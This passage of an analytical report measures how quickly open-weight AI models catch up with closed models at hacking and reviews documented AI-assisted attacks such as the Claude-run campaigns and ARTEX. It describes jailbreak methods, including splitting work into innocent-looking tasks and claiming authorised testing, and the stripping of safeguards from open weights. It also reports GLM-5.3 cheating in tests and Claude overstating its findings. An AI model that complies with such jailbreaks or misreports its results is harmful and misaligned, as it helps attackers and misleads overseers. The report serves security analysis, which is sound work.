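5. **Moving defences.** They held back exploit generators but only inconvenienced the makers of frameworks.
6. **Cheaper substitutes for criminals.** These hardly affect whether a tool gets built, since defenders build most of them. For the date of first criminal use, they may well belong at the top.
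7. **Legal limits.** None of the dates in the table would clearly have been different without them.

Four cases can't establish an order like this. Four techniques can be ranked in 24 ways, so a proposed cause that has nothing to do with speed still has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of speed by luck. With eight such causes, assumed independent, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (23/24)⁸, or about 29%. The two possible start dates for fuzzing give two different orders of speed, and being free to choose either raises the chance of a match to about half.

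The cases aren't independent. Driller combines AFL with angr, and Aitel wrote an early fuzzing kit before his company sold a framework. All four techniques are also famous, and studying the many forgotten research tools might suggest different causes.

The ranking therefore depends more on a few close comparisons, such as Bunny with AFL or Cobalt Strike with Sliver, than on the table. These comparisons reasonably support the first and last places, but adding a fifth technique could easily change the order in between.

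## How AI cyber capability passes from closed to open models

Closed AI models have so far been better at hacking than open-weight models, which anyone can download. But the leading open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models only a few months older. The causes that slowed the spread of fuzzing and symbolic execution don't all apply equally to AI, which helps explain why the delay is so short.

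### Which of the old causes still apply

How fast the older techniques spread depended most on how much skill their tools required. AI has a large advantage here because a language model takes instructions in ordinary English from the day it comes out, whereas Zalewski needed two attempts and six years to make coverage-guided fuzzing easy to use. Some skill was still necessary as of June, when Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that attackers couldn't yet simply ask an open-weight model to run a completely automated campaign, although such models already sped up experts' work.

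Two volunteers could take over AFL's code when its development stopped, but no group of volunteers has the computing power to train a leading AI model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites estimates that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for it. The spread of AI hacking capability therefore depends on the few companies that can afford to train a leading model and choose to publish it.

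Running a finished model is far cheaper, though it still takes more than a home computer. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* puts GLM-5.2, the predecessor of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, at 750 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up 750 gigabytes, nearly 50 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte laptop. But anyone can rent larger machines by the hour. Woodward and Rogoyski report that, according to Britain's NCSC, a full attempt to attack a simulated company network with the best public model of early 2026 cost about £65.

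Few people had a reason to maintain academic exploit generators. AI models have millions of lawful users who want help with programming, and a model that gets better at programming also gets better at hacking. The best evidence comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that tried to separate the two skills. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), it removed security-related data and exercises from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this filtering, and still did better than its predecessor.

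Customers in a lawful market can therefore fund hacking ability that none of them asked for. With the older techniques, customers sometimes steered development away from hacking, as when ForAllSecure's buyers moved Mayhem towards software testing. But a company that focuses a language model on ordinary programming can still make it better at hacking.

Machine checks help too, because developers can use them in training. A model tries an exercise many times, a program checks each result, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) describes training GLM-5.3 this way, with AI agents building the practice environments and programming challenges. The solver-based exploit generators were limited because a near miss looked like a complete failure. A language model, however, can learn from easier programming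 tasks first, and testers have found ways to reward partial progress. Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench test gives credit for 16 steps between reaching the faulty code and running the attacker's code.

Changing defences are probably less of an obstacle to AI models than they were to exploit generators, since a model can read about a new defence and change its plan. But the tests provide little evidence of this, because their simulated networks usually have no defenders.

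Legal limits may matter more for AI than they did for Metasploit, because a government has only a few companies to regulate. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which customers were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the same month, and no American order could switch that model off. AsiaOne reports that China proposed its own controls in October, which would ban exports of AI technology that generates malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. If China adopts and enforces them, they could affect the companies that now publish the strongest open-weight models.

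### How the capability gets out

An attacker who can rent a closed model and get it to help him doesn't have to wait for an open-weight one. The provider can monitor him and close his account, but it has trouble telling a criminal from a penetration tester, because both ask for the same work. Uren describes a hacker who got help from two closed models by saying that his targets had authorised him.

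Open weights let people run a model without going through its provider. AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, points out that nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Many won't need to do so. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the model refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, so it is unlikely to refuse a user who leaves out the malicious purpose.

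Anthropic judged GLM-5.3 more harshly. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, so the comparison isn't neutral. But even perfect safeguards would protect an open-weight model only until someone removed them.

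Developers can also copy some of a closed model's ability without seeing its parameters, through a method called distillation. They send the closed model many questions, collect its answers and train their own weaker model to give similar ones. This training replaces the trial and error otherwise needed to find good solutions, and it requires only the access that any customer has.

Distillation may pass on some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, did poorly at writing exploits. One possible reason is that closed services decline many hacking requests, which leaves few good answers to copy. The government testers who measured K3's weakness didn't offer this explanation, and the evidence for it is thin. If it is right, safeguards on closed models slow the spread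 of hacking ability both by turning away attackers and by depriving imitators of examples. Moonshot's filtering experiment suggests the second effect is limited, because a model that copies only programming still picks up a good deal of hacking ability.

Theft would be faster than any of this. Someone who stole a closed model's parameters could run the current best model without a provider monitoring its use. LLaMA is a partial precedent. Meta began sharing it with approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week its parameters were on a public forum. This shows that such files are easy to pass on once leaked, but because Meta had already handed out copies, it shows very little about how well companies guard a model they have never shared.

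The last channel is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a workflow. Publishing a good harness can make models that people already have more capable.

### Two release dates and a score

The capability lag is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that scores as well. To measure it, testers give both kinds of model the same tasks, find the earliest closed model that did as well as the new open-weight one, and subtract its release date from the open-weight model's.

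AISI did this in July 2026 with two sets of tests. One contained 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. Eighteen of these tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight called for an expert with at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task.

The other was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the usual unit for measuring and pricing a model's work.

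| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Short tasks | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Short tasks | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Simulated network | None (below Sonnet 4.5, September 2025) | Over 7 months |

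AISI's published estimate that open-weight models lag closed models by 4 to 7 months is based on GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at the time. In earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag appears to have shrunk.

The last row lies outside the published range. V4-Pro did worse on the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not the best available at the time. AISI was right to base its estimate on the strongest open-weight model, since an attacker can choose which one to download. But V4-Pro's results show that a model can be five months behind on short tasks and much further behind on long ones, which are more like attacks on real companies.

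AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell why a model gets stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, perhaps because it lacked the knowledge for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. A better harness might fix the second problem.

The testers did little to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They also warn that the comparison includes no closed models released after February 2026. Two much stronger closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came out in April, and the July figures don't measure how long open-weight models would take to match them.

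### What the open-weight models cost to run

The open-weight models came later but cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On the short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI didn't buy computing for the open-weight models from their developers, so actual costs could differ.

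Low prices let an attacker make more attempts. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), provided the attempts are independent. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts wouldn't help if the model always stalled at the same step, and on a real network each failure might set off an alarm. Woodward and Rogoyski note the NCSC's finding that current models' attacks tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect.

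### Other measurements

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores on which Epoch AI based the lag of six to seven months it reported in October. Each score combines several security tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, above March's GPT-5.4 (157) and slightly below two April models, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165).

Epoch's lag looks longer than AISI's because Epoch counted back from October. If it had counted from GLM-5.3's introduction in August, as AISI would, the same scores would give a lag of four to five months. The lag for open weights should be a little longer, because Z.ai first offered the model by subscription and promised to release the weights soon afterwards.

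The lag at release shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up, while defenders need the lag up to today to know what attackers can download now. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) shows how the second figure grows between releases. On an index of general ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed models when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although it was still the best open-weight model. If open-weight developers released a model every two months, each four months behind at release, the lag up to today would range from four to six months.

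Open models' lag behind closed ones in general ability is a poor measure of their lag in cyber ability. Epoch AI put the average general lag at four months in early 2026. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro at hacking, so its 64-day general lag is weak evidence of its cyber lag. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The research firm Lyptus measured security skills in early 2026. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, gives a 5.7-month lag for GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model. That is within AISI's range, though Lyptus used different tasks and a different model.

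Kimi K3 shows how much the answer can depend on what one counts. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American institutes, tested the model in July and found three things that give three different lags:

- **Average progress.** K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), an earlier AISI study, had put Opus 4.6 at 16 steps, so K3 was about five months behind.
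- **Complete attacks.** K3 took over the whole network in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so at all, in April, with three out of ten. By this measure K3 was about three months behind the first success, though it was less reliable.
- **Finished exploits.** ExploitBench asks a model to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 never got as far as running its own code. The most capable closed models managed it on 20 of the 41 on average, so K3 had no match among them and the lag was still open.

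K3 couldn't finish any of the exploits in ExploitBench, but it scored 32% overall because the test gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

Open models gained the missing ability soon afterwards. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 as 54.4%. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, which is four months older. The two scores come from different testers, but Fasano and colleagues also found that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. Some of its scores may be too high, however. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but break its instructions in separate tests.

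Most of these estimates fall between four and seven months when the lag is counted to the open-weight model's release. Their agreement is reassuring, but several of the studies share models and tests, so they are not fully independent.

### Why some reports said open models had caught up

In June 2026, some reports put GLM-5.2 level with Mythos. CAISI's tests, published in July, show that it wasn't close at writing exploits:

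| Model | ExploitBench | Hacking puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capability. Ordinary customers would have got less help, so the practical difference between GLM-5.2 and the closed models they could use was smaller than it appears in the table. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's overall security ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is consistent with AISI's four-month figure.

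Several comparisons in June measured open models against publicly available Claude models because few outsiders had access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes GLM-5.2 as a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Readers can easily mistake being close to a public Claude model for being close to Mythos.

Another was the choice of task. Finding a suspicious line of code is much easier than building an attack on it, so a test of finding flaws can make two very different models look alike. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* concluded that the public results supported GLM-5.2 as a serious aid to analysing vulnerabilities, but didn't prove that it matched Mythos at exploits or complete attacks. GLM-5.3 caused the same confusion in August, when it beat Mythos 5 by 84.5% to 83.8% on CyberGym,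 a test of reproducing known flaws, but trailed it on other security tests.

Some of the argument was also about policy. Uren's article has "moot" in its title, but he mainly compared an earlier Kimi model with the closed models of late 2025, and he acknowledged that Kimi was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. He meant that restricting Mythos couldn't work for long because open-weight models were improving so quickly. GLM-5.3's results two months later support that argument, but they don't make the June claims of parity true. Four months of restricted access may also have been worthwhile. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's selected partners used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

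### From months to ability

A lag of six months doesn't show how much weaker an open-weight model is. That depends on how fast the closed models are improving.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures AI cyber capability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model can complete. For example, AISI estimated that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, it calculated that the length of task the best models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months.

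An open-weight model that is L months behind has missed L/D doublings, where D is the doubling time. The length of task it can handle, as a share of what the best closed model can handle, is therefore

2^(−L/D)

With L = 6 and D = 4.7, the share is 2^(−1.28), or about 41%. If the best closed model can do a task that takes an expert ten hours, the open-weight model can do one that takes about four hours.

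| Lag | Share if the doubling time is 4.7 months | Share if it is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 55% | 71% |
| 6 months | 41% | 59% |
| 7 months | 36% | 55% |
| 10 months | 23% | 42% |

When closed models improve faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability, so a shorter lag doesn't always mean that open-weight models are catching up. If the best closed models' task length really doubled every 4.7 months throughout, open-weight models rose from 23–41% of that length in 2025 to 36–55% in mid-2026. If it doubled every eight months in 2025 and every 4.7 months later, their share fell from 42–59% to 36–55% despite the shorter lag.

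The doubling time is uncertain. AISI has expert timings for just over a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Encouragingly, the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. AISI also cites a similar figure of 4.2 months for software tasks from the research group METR. Lyptus estimated slower doubling times of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

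Lyptus's doubling time happens to equal its estimate of GLM-5's lag, which implies that GLM-5 could handle tasks half as long as those the best closed model could.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so the test can no longer measure the limit of its ability. Open-weight models were therefore probably further behind in May and June 2026 than the table suggests. AISI doesn't know whether these two models were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. If capability doubled every three months, a six-month lag would leave open-weight models at 25% of the closed models' level.

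The share of closed-model capability that open-weight models have reached matters most when defenders use the best closed models and attackers use open-weight ones, because it compares what the two sides can do on the same day. For a fixed ability, such as writing a working browser exploit, the lag in months is more useful. Once that lag has passed, an open-weight model has the full ability, and closed models' progress on harder tasks doesn't protect an unpatched browser.

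### How much the harness adds

Tests of models also test the harness around them, which some people think matters as much. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, argues that attack harnesses can "dramatically amplify" a model's abilities and that the risk increasingly comes from the whole system. Booz Allen let 18 models attack a realistic company network on their own. It scored them from the network's logs, so a model got no credit for merely claiming success. Its index averages a score for finding vulnerabilities and a score for progress through seven stages of an attack. In the original round, all but one of the models broke into the network, but only one could carry out the whole attack.

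Booz Allen sells security work to the US government and recommends that the government buy more of it. A ranking of models also can't show how much of a score comes from the harness, the software around the model. Measuring that requires testing the same model with different harnesses.

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tested a 1.2-billion-parameter model, more than 600 times smaller than GLM-5.2. They planted nine flaws in a program of about 550 lines that they had written. With the full harness, the system found all nine in about four minutes on a consumer laptop. The researchers then removed the handmade parts: a scanner for suspicious code patterns, a set of prepared inputs and a step that cleaned up the model's labels. Without these, the model pointed to two of the faulty lines and couldn't trigger any of the flaws.

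The nine-to-zero result is less dramatic than it sounds. The pattern scanner, the prepared inputs and AddressSanitizer accounted for seven of the nine flaws, and another part of the system had already found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading. In effect, Riegler and colleagues had built a conventional flaw-finding tool with a small language model attached. They had also improved the harness over five versions using the same nine flaws. They acknowledge all this. They argue that the model alone shouldn't get credit for the whole system's score, and they don't claim that systems matter more than models.

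They also describe AgentFlow, a system that searches automatically for better harnesses. With the model held fixed, success rates on 89 computer tasks ranged from about 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. AgentFlow improved a harness for an open-weight model and found ten zero-days in a widely used browser, two of which let an attacker escape the sandbox. The browser's maker confirmed all ten, which makes them much stronger evidence than the planted flaws. The work took 192 graphics processors seven days, or about 32,000 processor-hours, which would cost around $65,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each processor.

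The model clearly matters too. CAISI ran ExploitBench with the same software for every model, and the scores ranged from 21.4% to 57.2%, a factor of 2.7. AgentFlow reports a factor of four for harnesses. The two factors come from different tests, and the bottom of a public ranking probably includes some poor harnesses that no serious attacker would choose, so comparing them doesn't show which matters more. eWeek cites a comparison in which both the model and the harness changed. GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 security puzzles, and Claude Opus solved 35 in another company's harness, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the harness.

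Letting a model work longer can also make up for a lag. Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex another try at the tasks it had failed, with a limit of ten million tokens instead of two million. The length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours, which equals about ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling time. Some of the gain must come from the second try itself, and nobody has shown that open-weight models benefit as much. AISI has found that recent models benefit most from a higher limit.

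A good harness still takes skill to build, much as symbolic execution took skill to use. Riegler and colleagues spent months on theirs and had to catch an error that made early results look perfect. They concede that this difficulty keeps the typical attacker from building one, but expect harnesses to become commodities once somebody publishes them. A harness is ordinary software, so attackers can copy a published one for free and use it to improve an open-weight model they downloaded months ago. The capability lag doesn't reflect this improvement, because it changes only when somebody releases a new model.

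## What attackers have done with AI so far

An attacker can automate a break-in with a downloadable model and a free harness. It is harder to establish whether attackers have used these tools, and the evidence varies widely in quality.

An observed attack is the best evidence of how attackers use AI, because investigators have recovered logs, prompts or malware that show what the AI did. Forum posts show that criminals are interested in AI, but criminals also use forums to boast and advertise. A controlled study shows what people or models can do in a laboratory. The weakest evidence is inference from what AI can do, which was the basis for the Five Eyes warning of June 2026. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* points out that the agencies cited no secret sources, and much of their reasoning matched what outside experts had said for months.

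*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger, collects published reports of attacks in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI.

| Year | Reported attacks | Attacks in which AI did some of the attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

The share in the last column rose from 16% in 2025 to 45% in 2026. In the other attacks, AI only assisted a person, for example by faking a colleague's face on a video call. The ledger's compilers grade 146 of the 289 cases as confirmed, but only 57 were reported by two or more independent publishers. They warn that because they count reports, part of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI.

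### Two campaigns that ran on Claude

*Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) describes an extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025. A criminal used Claude to scan networks, break into them and collect passwords. The model also chose which data to steal, how much money to demand and how to word the threats. Anthropic counted at least 17 victims.

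Anthropic observed this attack because it could read the criminal's exchanges with its model. The attack is an early case of a financially motivated criminal delegating most of an intrusion to AI, in this case a rented closed model.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a second campaign, which it had detected in September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful. To get past the model's safeguards, the operators split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a security company on authorised tests.

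Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six important decisions in each intrusion. If those percentages measure labour, an operator who does the remaining 10 to 20% could run five to ten times as many intrusions as before. That is an upper limit, because it assumes that checking the model's work takes no extra time. Anthropic reported that Claude's output often overstated its findings and sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

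Outside researchers doubted how much the campaign proved. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces that other defenders could have searched for, so nobody else could check its account. It also sells the model and promotes the idea that defenders need such models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) notes that the group used AI to coordinate ordinary open-source hacking tools on a larger scale and invented no new attacks. The paper also cites a rebuttal that stresses how often such attempts fail.

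The campaign probably happened much as Anthropic described it, since a company gains little by inventing a story about spies misusing its product. The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's own estimate, though, and Anthropic is an interested party. Even if the figure is right, it applies to a state-backed group, not to ordinary attackers.

### HexStrike-AI and Villager

HexStrike-AI appeared in the summer of 2025 as a free harness that connects language models to many existing security tools. In early September the security company Check Point warned that criminals were already discussing it on underground forums. They wanted to use it against flaws in Citrix network equipment that had become public on 26 August. Some posters offered access to machines they said they had broken into.

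A month later, Schneier, Adkins and Evron referred to hackers "using" HexStrike-AI, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Forum posts show that criminals took an interest within days, but not that the tool worked, because a seller can break into a machine by ordinary means and credit a fashionable new tool. No public investigation from that time connects HexStrike-AI to a named victim.

The evidence that attackers have used Villager is weaker still. Villager uses a DeepSeek model to choose and run the steps of an attack. Cyberspike, a Chinese company, released it on the Python Package Index in July 2025, and it was downloaded about 11,000 times in two months. Researchers who examined it feared that criminals would adopt it, as they had Cobalt Strike. But download counts include researchers, curious programmers and automated copying, and there was no well-documented attack using Villager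 that year.

### RAND's tests of novices and agents

RAND has tested how much AI helps people who can't already hack, using Capture the Flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in security. They had eight hours and access to the best chatbots of August 2025.

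Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the chatbots made no statistically significant difference. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

The researchers then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

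Most of the change probably comes from the agent doing work that a chatbot leaves to the novice. With a chatbot, the novice has to type the suggested commands, notice when one fails and explain the failure. An agent runs the commands itself, reads any errors and tries something else. But RAND changed the model and the harness at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

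The paper's title slightly overstates what the experiment showed. The first half tested human participants, but in the second half the researchers operated the agent themselves. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could do the same. That's plausible given how simple the prompts were, but a novice might choose the wrong target or fail to notice a stuck process. In at least one case, a model also built on progress another model had already made on the same system, which saved time and money.

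The challenges had no defenders either. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in which someone tries to detect and stop the attack. They also conclude that novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now", but they infer this about real networks from exercises.

### What criminals said on their forums

If AI had given novices such power, they would probably talk about it. Hughes and colleagues looked for such discussions in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. By 10 December 2025, the collection contained 97,895 threads that mentioned AI and had started after 1 November 2022, the month ChatGPT was released. The researchers used software to sort these threads by topic and analysed 3,203 closely. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

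The researchers found plenty of interest in AI among forum members but little change in how they hacked. They saw no credible account of anyone using a language model to find a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve an attack. Experienced programmers used chatbots to fix errors and write routine code, often for their day jobs. One forum member warned that anyone without a basic grasp of programming wouldn't know which part of the generated code was broken.

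"Dark AI" products, advertised as chatbots without safeguards, got a lot of press but few positive reviews. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Ways around mainstream models' safeguards became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues had expected to be critical of safeguards, but concluded that the extra trouble of getting around them discouraged use on a large scale.

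AI had made more difference to fraud. Forum members used it to fill websites with text to earn advertising money, run fake social media accounts and keep up romance scams. These schemes earn little per victim and already depended on automation, so cheaper text helped. Even so, many members complained of falling income, partly because people were asking chatbots instead of visiting websites.

Hughes and colleagues' explanation for the lack of change in hacking also helps reconcile their results with RAND's. Ready-made scripts were already plentiful on the forums, so a tool that writes a new one helps a beginner very little, even if, as Sperisen and colleagues argue, Claude Code can now write on demand the attack code that novices once needed from somebody else. Technical skill was seldom what held these businesses back. They had more trouble finding customers, getting paid and avoiding bans.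 The forums therefore show that novices had little reason to use the abilities RAND measured.

Hughes and colleagues later extended the data to 10 July 2026. From January, many forum members began using Claude for programming, as legitimate companies did, but still mostly for generic code. Many announced a finished project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. The researchers concluded that up to mid-2026 there was "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" on the hacking side.

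This is the best evidence on ordinary, low-level offenders, but it is incomplete. Anybody can join these forums, while organised gangs meet in private, and someone with a method that works has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers answer that real gains would have produced a trade in tools and guides, as earlier techniques did. That argument is fair over three years but weaker over a few months. The topic counts also miss many threads. When the researchers checked their software on boards devoted to AI, it failed to assign 43.7% of the threads to any topic.

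The dates matter most because the data end on 10 July, before Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 and before the first known attacks using a harness called ARTEX.

### ARTEX

ARTEX is an open-source penetration-testing framework that lets language models work through an attack. It connects existing models to the hacking programs that testers use (Lazzaroni, 2026, *ARTEX*). HexStrike-AI and Villager offered the same kind of harness a year earlier.

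The FBI warned in November that attackers had used ARTEX around the world since at least August 2026, according to ISSSource's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026). The targets included manufacturers, banks, hospitals, governments, and defence and semiconductor companies. The attackers automated several phases of the break-ins, from scouting a network to taking data out of it. Lazzaroni reports that in some documented cases they gained privileged access, the kind an administrator has, in under three hours.

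Researchers at Check Point also saw inside some of the attackers' consoles, the web pages from which they control the tool. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) describes operators who set a goal and left the agents to find and exploit flaws and carry on, often with very little human involvement. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, calls hackers who work this way "AI agent babysitters".

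The FBI's warning and Check Point's observations make ARTEX the best public evidence that attackers other than a few spies and pioneers now let AI carry out intrusions. In *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*, Zorz (2026) says that ARTEX is following the same path as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, but much faster. Cobalt Strike took about four years to reach well-documented criminal use and Metasploit took about five, though better detection must explain some of the difference from ARTEX.

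The number of attackers is much less certain. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly reachable when it looked. A month later, researchers had counted 8,427 exposed consoles, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). About 90% of them first appeared after ARTEX was gone from GitHub, so removing the original code didn't stop people from installing copies.

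The number of consoles doesn't equal the number of attackers, though. The researchers counted internet addresses, so a user who moves to a new server may be counted twice. More than a third of the systems in Check Point's count were no longer live, which suggests that people often change servers or stop using the tool. Some of the rest surely belong to professional testers, students and researchers, because ARTEX is a testing tool.

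The counts also don't show how skilled the users are. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) warns that such platforms lower the skill an attacker needs, and ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) says people with minimal computer skills can use the tool. Both statements describe what the tool makes possible rather than who has used it. Beginners may well be among its users, but the FBI's list of targets includes defence and semiconductor companies, which would interest a government's spies as well as a criminal gang.

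There are other tools like ARTEX. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security company TrendAI analysed, all involving autonomous or AI-assisted attacks. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike documented activity aimed at more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, though the attackers didn't necessarily get in.

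### Black October

In October 2026 so many serious vulnerabilities and break-ins became public that people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". *AISN #84*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), attributes the month's events to AI finding flaws and helping hackers exploit them. The evidence that AI found flaws is much better than the evidence that it helped hackers exploit them.

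The most alarming disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They let an outsider run code on a vulnerable server. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found the flaws separately. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of the week, says the companies used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to find the flaws and build the exploits.

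An audit paid for by a German public agency had already found one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's maintainers didn't fix it because they had more pressing problems, couldn't agree on a fix and didn't see how anyone could exploit it. In 2026, AI helped turn it into a working attack. Other maintainers also have old reports of flaws they set aside because they saw no way to exploit them, and they can no longer assume those flaws are harmless.

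After news of the flaws leaked, PHP's maintainers released the fix a day early, on 21 October. European governments took websites offline that day. According to Silcock, attackers were already exploiting the flaws when the fix appeared. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no exploitation as of 21 October but added the flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities five days later (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

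Attackers used PHP2Shell after defenders had found it with AI. It is unclear whether the attackers also used AI. They may have, since a model can work backwards from a patch to an exploit, but the leaks had also given them a start.

| Event | What AI is known to have done | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Helped defenders find the flaws and build exploits | Calif and Wiz |
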